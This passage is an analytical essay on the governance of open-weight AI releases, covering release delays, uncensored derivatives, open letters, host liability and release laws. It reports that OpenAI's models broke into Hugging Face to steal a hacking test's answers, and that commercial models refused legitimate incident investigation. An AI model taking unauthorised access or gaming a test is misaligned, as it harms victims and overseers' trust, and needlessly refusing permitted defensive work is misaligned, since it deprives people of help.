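### OpenAI's delay

OpenAI provides the clearest recent case of a developer delaying the release of open weights for safety reasons. In July 2025, about a week before the planned release of its open-weight model, chief executive Sam Altman announced that the company needed more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He could not say how long this would take. It was the second postponement, according to Somatirtha's *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model*. OpenAI published the weights the following month as gpt-oss.

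Altman said he was concerned that OpenAI could not undo the release. No outside body ordered the delay, so it is at least consistent with a working norm, though OpenAI may have acted on its own judgment with little thought for what others expected. The company also had good commercial reasons to avoid an embarrassing release. The delay lasted only weeks, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were already available to anyone who wanted a capable open model.

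### Refusals as censorship

Makers of uncensored derivatives often follow a different norm, under which a model should do what its user asks and a refusal is censorship. On this view, a company in another country has no right to decide which questions people may ask software on their own computers, and the person who misuses an answer is responsible for the result.

Chinese models are the best example for this argument. Developers in China have to comply with state controls on information, and their models may refuse to discuss politically sensitive subjects. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* cites an analysis by two Stanford groups which found that users who have the weights can often remove these restrictions fairly easily, although deeper biases may remain. Few people outside the Chinese government would blame someone for publishing a version that answers questions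 about Chinese politics. But removing a refusal about explosives relies on the same control of the weights, and users can call either result uncensored.

The case against such derivatives depends on what else the model can do, and some models refuse little even without being altered. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in its tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

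The censorship argument is much weaker for tasks involving weapons, because people harmed by a weapon can't reject it the way a reader can reject a political opinion. A community could reasonably approve of removing refusals on political topics while condemning the removal of refusals about weapons. But people who value uncensored models for their completeness would be unlikely to adopt this norm.

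### The July 2026 letter on openness

In July 2026 US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies responded with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August. The signatories include Amazon, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI.

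The letter describes openness as something like a public good, though it doesn't use the term. Startups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without paying to train one. Rival companies can adapt it, which lowers prices, and customers can keep their data on their own machines without depending on one supplier. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that a provider also can't change or retire a model its users already hold. That advantage had become more obvious in June, when Anthropic switched off two of its models worldwide after an American export-control order because it could not practically enforce a rule about users' nationality, according to The Next Web.

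On safety, the letter's signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, and that many outside researchers will find flaws that a single company misses. Closed models can also fail or be breached, and relying on a few of them would create single points of failure. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose prohibition and favor protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

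That phrase recalls Kilcher's demand for one concrete example of harm from GPT-4chan. By the time such harm appears, everyone who wants an open model may already have it. In the letter, which is addressed to governments, the signatories don't claim that developers should publish every model, but they also don't commit to any test before a release.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. In the company's response three days later (Anthropic, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter on access, competition and customers' control, but doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing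 and distributing a defense would take years. Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thought the tests would have to be global to work.

Both positions suit the businesses of those who hold them. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones, while many of the signatories sell chips, computing or services that people use to run open models. On the factual dispute, Amodei has the better argument about biology, where a defense takes much longer than an attack. The letter is more persuasive about software, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix a flaw. Even there, somebody has to install the fix before an attacker exploits the flaw.

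In this episode, the peer pressure fell on the company that refused to endorse openness. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier lab that declined to sign, and as increasingly isolated from developers, policymakers and partners. Some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. A smaller developer unsure whether to publish a model would have seen that a company can also lose allies for being cautious.

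Some employees of frontier AI companies also pressed for caution. On 28 July, 1,324 of them signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI development. One signatory was Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, which also signed the letter on openness. The two letters are compatible, since the letter on openness concerns the weights of finished models and the employees' letter concerns the speed of research. But both are appeals to the government, and neither includes a request that developers hold one another to a standard for releases.

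### Institutions that catch mistakes

In such a divided field, it is debatable whether a developer should defer to the group at all. Armstrong accepts the reasoning behind the principle of conformity but gives examples of existing institutions that can make conformity unnecessary. A researcher who finds a promising molecule in a computer search for malaria drugs should almost certainly pass it on despite possible side effects, because the later stages of drug development exist to discover such problems. Markets similarly benefit from entrepreneurs who overrate their own ideas, because the few successes can justify the many failures.

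Neither example carries over well to open weights. A failed company mostly hurts its founders and investors, while a dangerous model can hurt people who had no part in it. The model also can't be withdrawn if a later stage of testing finds a problem. Armstrong suggests that small companies need to worry less about the curse than large ones because governments can more easily regulate small companies' products away afterward. That is sensible for most products, but governments can't recall released weights, whether they come from a small developer or from Google.

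Armstrong also shows how internal review can fail. Scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous to study them answered their critics with internal reviews, reviews by colleagues with similar priorities, and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. These methods were designed for ordinary research, not for research with a small chance of causing a disaster. A developer that relies on its own safety team to approve a release is in a similar position.

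### Lone actors who did good

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that history favors people who act alone. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who promoted handwashing, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. Bostrom and colleagues partly agree. They write that "it is not at all clear" that universal adoption of their principle would historically have done more good than harm, since much progress came from mavericks whom existing institutions tried to suppress. The 2013 version of their paper acknowledges that the principle could have required Galileo to obey the Church.

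They reply that the curse may have done some good even if it is real. Fear of punishment, loyalty and conformity have always discouraged people from acting alone. If these pressures made lone action too rare, the curse would have pushed it back toward the right level. The essay accepts this but points out that the same pressures exist today, so a principle of conformity would add to them. It recommends arguing about the specific harms of a proposed act instead of appealing to a general rule.

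Many of the famous examples do not really test the principle because, as a commenter on the essay observes, the curse arises among people who share a goal but disagree about the facts. Schindler did not share the Nazis' goals, and Tubman had no reason to defer to slaveholders. Semmelweis is a better counterexample because other doctors also wanted their patients to live. But a hospital could have tried handwashing and stopped if it proved useless.

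History is also a poor guide to how often lone actors were right. People remember the dissenters who proved correct and forget most of the others, and until recently very few individuals could do lasting damage to the whole world. One commenter calls this a case of the curse "being good until it suddenly isn't". Another replies that every age has been able to call itself exceptional. That is a fair warning against applying conformity everywhere, but open weights differ because of how much harm a particular model could do and because nobody can recall it, whether or not the present age is exceptional.

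### When the group shares one bias

Deferring to a group helps only if its members form their opinions with some independence. A comment on the same essay gives the example of a population in which 90% take their opinions on some topic from one guru. An act the guru favors then seems to have broad support, while an act the guru's followers oppose looks like the whim of a minority, even if everyone else has thought it through independently and approved it.

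If 20 holders of a dangerous model vote on whether to release it, and each wrongly favors release 5% of the time, the majority almost never errs as long as they judge independently. If all 20 follow one adviser who errs 5% of the time, the majority also errs 5% of the time. With five independent advisers, each followed by four holders, the majority errs in about 1 case in 860. That is far worse than with 20 independent judgments, but much better than the 23% chance of a wrong release if the holders follow the same five advisers and any one of them can act alone.

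When the danger is a harmful release, a few independent opinions are enough to make deference worthwhile. But if everyone shares the same exaggerated fear of a useful model, the group will block it, and only a dissenter could publish it. The commenter's remedy, which is very similar to Bostrom and colleagues' idea of moral deference, is "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." People should form their own opinions and argue for them, but consult a range of views before they act. This approach works only if dissenters can speak without losing their jobs or friends, and strong norms tend to make that harder.

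The open letters show that a signature count is a poor measure of how many signatories reached their view independently. The 235 companies did not all assess the risks independently, and many of them profit from open models. The 360 critics of GPT-4chan came largely from universities and big laboratories with similar ideas about research ethics. A developer who wants to conform also has to choose which group to follow, and can easily pick the one that already agrees with them.

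### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 gave both sides new material. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent broke into some of the company's systems and left a record of more than 17,000 events. Staff first tried to use leading commercial AI models to work out what the agent had done. The providers' safeguards blocked their requests because the evidence was full of real attack commands, and they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days.

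Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models had carried out the attack. They had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a hacking test they were taking. Their tendency to refuse such tasks had been reduced for the test. Keeping the models' weights private did not prevent the harm, which supports the letter's warning that closed models are not inherently safe.

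The incident also supports the argument for lone releasers. If every developer had followed a norm against publishing models with strong hacking skills, Hugging Face would not have had GLM-5.2 when it needed help quickly. Delangue concluded that safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", a view he had long held as head of a company that hosts open models. In its more cautious disclosure, Hugging Face wrote that the experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

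GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it did not refuse, which would also make it useful to an attacker. Hugging Face's investigation is a documented benefit, but criminals who use the model at home have strong reason to hide what they do with it. One public success therefore can't show that the release did more good than harm.

The case is also weaker evidence for the letter's claim that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. OpenAI's attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable unreleased model. GLM-5.2 was a few months behind even the older GPT-5.5 on such tasks, yet it was good enough to read the logs. Defenders who must find new flaws before an attacker does may well need something stronger. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) puts the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities,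 so a defender who relied only on open models would often be behind.

A provider could have helped Hugging Face without publishing anything. OpenMined, which develops technology for controlled access to data and models, argues that the commercial models could do the work but their providers could not check who was asking. With proof that the logs came from Hugging Face's own systems, a provider could have made a narrow exception. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access program for cyber defenders. Such a program would solve the problem of refusals for organizations that join before an attack, but they would still have to send sensitive evidence to another company. Hugging Face valued GLM-5.2 partly because the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left its own machines.

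The blocked requests may be the result of one company's safeguards being too strict for this purpose. If so, they are weak evidence of a bias shared by cautious companies across the industry. Hugging Face refers to "providers" in the plural, but Fortune (2026) mentions only one unnamed American company. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names two models that refused, Claude Opus and Fable, both from Anthropic.

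It is also not clear that Z.ai acted against the group when it released GLM-5.2. Under the principle of conformity, a developer should give weight to what others think, and others may think a model should be open. Eight days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, most of the industry's largest companies signed a letter in favor of open weights. If Z.ai had asked them beforehand, a majority might have told it to go ahead.

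## Whether restraint reaches the most risk-tolerant releaser

A developer can ask the rest of the field for its opinion and then ignore the answer, or never ask. Skeptics about hosts, licenses and norms worry mainly about this developer, and their argument has three premises:

1. Hosts, licenses and norms bind only releasers who need a host, a license or a good name.
2. The most risk-tolerant releaser needs none of these.
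3. One release is enough for the harm to happen.

If all three are true, these mechanisms restrain only the people who would have held back anyway, and the harm happens regardless.

The claim that the mechanisms bind only people who need something is roughly right, but as long as people depend on a host, it can restrain them even if they have no respect for its rules. Hugging Face could remove the version of GLM-5.3 marketed for offensive cyber operations, whatever its uploader wanted, because the files were on its servers.

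### Who complies matters more than how many

In the earlier example, 20 developers hold the same dangerous model and each independently has a 5% chance of releasing it, so the chance of at least one release is 64%. If 18 of them keep an agreement not to release it, only two might still release it, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. Partial compliance works well here because every developer is equally likely to release the model, so it makes no difference which 18 comply.

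Real developers differ in how much risk they will accept. Suppose that 18 of the 20 are cautious, with a 1% chance of releasing the model, while the other two are eager, with a 50% chance. The average is 5.9%, not far from before, but the chance of at least one release is now 1 − 0.99¹⁸ × 0.5², or 79%. How far it falls depends on who complies:

| Who holds back | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|
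| Nobody | 79% |
| The 18 cautious holders | 75% |
| One of the two eager holders | 58% |
| Both eager holders | 17% |
| 18 holders picked at random | 12% on average |

The 18 cautious holders make up 90% of the group, but their compliance lowers the risk by only four percentage points, while compliance by a single eager holder lowers it by 21. If compliance were unrelated to caution, 18 compliant holders would include both eager ones about four times in five, which is why the random selection lowers the risk so much. A high compliance rate is therefore little evidence of low risk unless we know which holders did not comply.

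A mechanism can also help without stopping the eager holders completely. If it cuts each one's chance of releasing the model from 50% to 25%, the overall risk falls from 79% to 53%, a much larger drop than perfect obedience from the other 18 holders would produce.

Some evidence suggests that developers who are careful in one way tend to be careful in others. Among the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined, every model with a use policy also stated its license. The amount of safety information in a model's documentation depended mostly on its developer. Documentation from Meta and Google used many terms from a US government list of AI risks, while documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models used few. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in safety information, so developers who leave it out do not seem to lose downloads.

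The wording of a model's documentation is a poor measure of how much risk its developer will take. Meta's documentation is among the most detailed, yet Meta published its Llama weights while several rivals kept their best models private. Yannic Kilcher was willing to publish a model trained on hate speech, but he accepted Hugging Face's decision to block it. Cautious developers are probably more likely to comply with restrictions, but some eager releasers comply too.

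### What each kind of releaser depends on

How much the most risk-tolerant releaser needs from other people varies with who that releaser is. Licenses matter least, because a developer who trains a model from scratch needs nobody's license for the weights. Somebody who modifies a model does, but can choose one with a permissive license. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, and by June 2026 Llama was the only model family from the six leading open-weight developers to keep a custom license, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. The other dependences differ more:

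| Releaser | Need for a host | Need for a good name | Other dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company | Low | High | Courts, shareholders, home government |
| Start-up seeking users | High | High | Investors |
| State-backed laboratory | Low | Mostly at home | Public money and computers |
| Pseudonymous modifier | High, but many hosts will do | Only among admirers | Someone else's base model |
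| Group with pooled computers | High so far | Moderate | An organizing company, storage, chips |

A listed company has a lot to lose from a lawsuit or a scandal, and it can't hide. But its commercial interests may favor release, and it may have enough influence to change the rules. Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* lists IBM, Dell and Palantir among the signatories of the July letter on openness. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarizes New York Times reporting, says executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that OpenAI and Anthropic would persuade the White House to restrict open-weight models. The executives argued against restrictions in private messages and calls, and the administration set aside the sanctions it had been considering.

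If Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face goes through, Nvidia will also own the main host, and no outside company could remove its models from the site. Huang's promise to accept models from every developer does not settle which models are too dangerous to host.

Start-ups depend on investors and users, and both usually want them to publish. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* describes how Arcee AI, a small American company, bet much of its remaining cash in late 2025 on building the strongest open-weight model it could. The main training run took 33 days. A company in that position would find it very hard to shelve the finished model because of a worrying safety test. But it needs business customers to trust it and a host where they can find its model, so a host could influence it by insisting on tests. Investors could also influence start-ups. Nvidia,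 which has put money into Reflection AI, Poolside and Thinking Machines, could make safety testing a condition of such investments, but it also profits when more people run open models.

A state-backed laboratory can do without most of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. If a commercial host refused its files, such a laboratory could distribute them from a university server. It still depends on the government that funds it, which can forbid a release. Nothing suggests that the Swiss model is dangerous, but restraint would be difficult if a government wanted to spread a risky model for strategic reasons, because only that government could stop the laboratory.

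Pseudonymous modifiers have little to fear from courts or employers, but they need somewhere to host their files. A large model's weights can take up several hundred gigabytes, and Hugging Face stores them for free and provides an audience. Stokel-Walker found that the uploader of the removed GLM-5.3 derivative, known only as Audnai, stayed on the site afterward and advertised an "unrestricted" version of another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1. Closing the account would have inconvenienced Audnai more than removing one model did, though Audnai could have opened another account.

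### Training without an owner

The releaser who comes closest to needing nobody is a group that trains a model on its members' own computers. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a language model with 72 billion parameters that at least 70 participants trained together over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with the right hardware could join or leave without asking permission. Training went in rounds:

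1. Each participant trained a full copy of the model for about 20 minutes on its own share of the text.
2. It compressed the resulting changes more than 146-fold and uploaded them.
3. A validator program scored the uploads, partly by checking whether they improved the model, and selected up to 20.
4. Every participant downloaded the selected changes, averaged them and updated its copy.

A blockchain, a shared public ledger, coordinated the participants and rewarded them for their work. The finished weights are available under an Apache license.

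The participants had always meant to publish the model, but they could hardly have kept it secret if they had changed their minds. About 24 were active at a time, and each had a complete copy. If each had a 5% chance of publishing it against the wishes of the rest, the chance of a release would have been 71%.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) splits the model into seven stages and gives each participant only one. If the split works as intended, no participant can leak the whole model. In a public run, 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days. The split could also make it harder to decide who is responsible for the model.

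A company had a central role in each project. Avraham and colleagues' company, Pluralis Research, ran the service that admitted participants to one project and the services that saved the model's progress, although they write that "no single entity owns or orchestrates the cluster". Covenant AI led the other project. Its participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage service, and each was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200s, which are expensive data center chips. The finished model is on Hugging Face. A court or regulator that wanted to stop either project would have known whom to contact, although a later group could use the published methods without a company in charge.

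These models are also weak by current standards. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. For now, the group that would be hardest to hold responsible is years behind the leading AI companies.

### Modifiers need someone else's model

The people most willing to release a risky model are often not the most capable developers. Removing a model's refusals does not make it more intelligent, so an uncensored derivative can be only about as capable as the best model someone else has published. Stokel-Walker found derivatives advertised for cyberattacks or as unrestricted, including versions of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 and DeepSeek V4.1, which come from three Chinese companies. If those companies had kept their weights private, the people who modified them would have had to use weaker models.

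This dependence extends well beyond uncensored models. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage other developers' models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the most downloaded uploader was one of these intermediaries, a group called lmstudio-community, with 16.4% of downloads, followed by DeepSeek with 9.6%. Intermediaries can help a model reach far more people, but only after a developer has published it.

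The skeptic's argument therefore leaves out an indirect effect. Norms and reputation may have no influence on a pseudonymous modifier, but they can still limit which models the modifier has to work with, by influencing a few companies that care about customers and governments. *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* counts six major developers of leading open-weight models, in three countries. That is few enough to negotiate with, which would be impossible with everyone able to fine-tune a model.

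Even if only a few developers can build a dangerous model, nearly all of them must hold back for restraint to work. If six developers each independently have a 50% chance of publishing a model with some dangerous capability in a given year, modifiers have a 98% chance of getting one. If five of the six hold back, the chance is still 50%. An agreement among American developers alone would be even less useful. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten models used most in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, had open weights, and that Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. Restraint also can't withdraw models that are already public, so it can only limit how quickly modifiers get better ones.

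Developers can protect a base model without withholding it. Casper and colleagues review experiments in which researchers removed text about dangerous subjects from the training data, which significantly reduced the models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons. One method used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. Someone modifying the model can quickly remove its refusals, but restoring missing knowledge of a whole scientific field takes suitable data and more training.

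Filtering training data does not work for everything. One attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective, and removing toxic text does little to stop someone from making a model toxic later. Hacking knowledge is particularly difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same information. Casper and colleagues also accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make undoing it a lot of work.

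Some developers of base models may depend on closed models. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot AI of distillation, meaning that it trained Kimi K3 on the answers of Anthropic's model Fable. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) says that in October 2026 Anthropic reported distillation attempts on an industrial scale and introduced countermeasures. One prevents users from editing the history of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. If Moonshot and others do rely on distillation, such measures could slow them down without depending on hosting platforms, licenses or community norms, and would work the same way in every country. How much these developers would lose is uncertain, since they also do a great deal of their own research.

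### Many small harms or one large one

Whether one release is enough to defeat everyone else's restraint depends on the kind of harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This abuse grows with the number of people who find and run a model, so a copy that survives on an obscure site does less damage than one on a popular page.

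A catastrophic attack is different because one capable group may be enough to carry it out. Suppose 10,000 people would use an easily available model to make abusive images, and ten organized groups would each have a 5% chance of carrying out a mass-casualty attack with its help. A host then removes the model, which turns away 80% of the casual users and none of the groups. The number of people making abusive images falls from 10,000 to 2,000, but the chance of at least one attack stays at 40%. Even if the removal stopped half of the groups, that chance would fall only to 23%.

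These numbers are invented, and the second part of the example is more speculative than the first. Nobody appears to have documented a mass-casualty attack that depended on an open-weight model. An attacker would also need materials, skill and luck, so publishing a dangerous model does not necessarily lead to a disaster. But the example shows why evidence from image models is a poor guide to the worst risks. Researchers could find that removal had cut downloads by 80% and still learn nothing about the few people who matter most.

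Removing uncensored models from easy access may prevent some kinds of cyberattack more than others. Fraud and ransomware grow with the number of people who can carry them out, so making an uncensored model harder to get could reduce them. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, was worried about this kind of attack when he complained that frontier capability was now available to anyone "regardless of intent". An attack on a power grid or a hospital network may need only one competent team, so removing a model would do little to prevent one. Delaying the model's release by a few months may still be valuable if defenders use the time to find and fix flaws.

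The skeptic is therefore mostly wrong about harms that grow with the number of users, because making a released model harder to find and use can still reduce them. The skeptic's argument is much stronger for a catastrophe, because a mechanism then has to prevent or delay the release of the base model itself and influence nearly every developer able to produce one.

### Making hosts liable

Governments and businesses can put more pressure on releasers who do not comply voluntarily. One way is to make hosts legally responsible for what they carry, since regulators can find hosts more easily than most modifiers. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, citing Axios, reports that American officials considered an executive order imposing security requirements and liability on US companies that host Chinese models. According to the New York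 Times report, officials also discussed banning American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers of open models.

These proposals would have targeted models by nationality, so a host would have faced legal trouble for a harmless Chinese model but not for a dangerous American one. A rule based on what a model can do or how its uploader advertises it would be fairer, but the host would then have to judge purpose and capability, which Hugging Face already finds difficult. The host might then remove anything doubtful.

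Dean W. Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, wrote that some regulatory risk would make heavily regulated businesses avoid Chinese models, but too much would scare off the large cloud companies and drive start-ups to "sketchier providers". American liability rules would leave room for this displacement because they would apply to Hugging Face but not to hosts such as ModelScope in China. They would work best if other countries adopted similar rules, just as blocking pirate sites worked in Britain only when internet providers blocked many at once. The administration had not taken this route by autumn. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", and as of mid-October the US had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its main trade blacklist over distillation.

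### Payment companies

Payment companies pushed Civitai and then Tensor.Art to restrict models of real people, which no government had managed to do. They can apply the same terms to customers in many countries, so they depend less on jurisdiction than a law does. But they can threaten only businesses that take payments through them. A modifier who gives models away has no income to lose, and a state-backed laboratory gets its money from the government. Participants in Covenant-72B earned their rewards through a blockchain, outside the card networks, although anyone exchanging these for ordinary money would probably have to use a regulated business.

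Payment companies may gain more influence as open models grow too large for home computers and people pay others to run them. According to Mozilla, the payment processor Stripe agreed in August 2026 to buy OpenRouter. After the purchase, Stripe could decide directly which models OpenRouter's customers can use. Such decisions can be quick and effective, but a payment company makes them to protect its business, and outsiders have little say in them.

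### Laws on release

A law requiring tests before publication would address the skeptic's worry most directly, because it would apply to developers whether or not they cared about their reputation. The American program that took shape in August 2026 is voluntary, and officials told companies at a White House meeting on 4 August that it would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The companies expected at the meeting included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which keep their strongest models closed. This is close to the case in which the 18 cautious holders comply and the two eager ones carry on. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended a flexible approach by arguing that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be out of date within 48 hours.

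The European Union and California have mandatory rules, but Chae and colleagues note that these apply mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. By that estimate, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth of the European threshold and less than a hundredth of the Californian one. Exempting such a weak model is reasonable. But as training methods improve, a group of the same size will be able to build a more capable model while staying below the same thresholds, and removing a model's refusals takes hardly any computation.

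Jurisdiction limits release laws even more than it limits host liability. A government can forbid developers on its own territory to publish a model, but once a foreign developer has published one, the government can only make the files harder to get or riskier to use. It might try to stop the foreign developer earlier by controlling the supply of chips. Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips illegally, which suggests that some Chinese developers still want American hardware. They may not need it for much longer, since Z.ai trained GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. If other Chinese developers can do the same, only the Chinese government will be able to make them test a model before publishing it.
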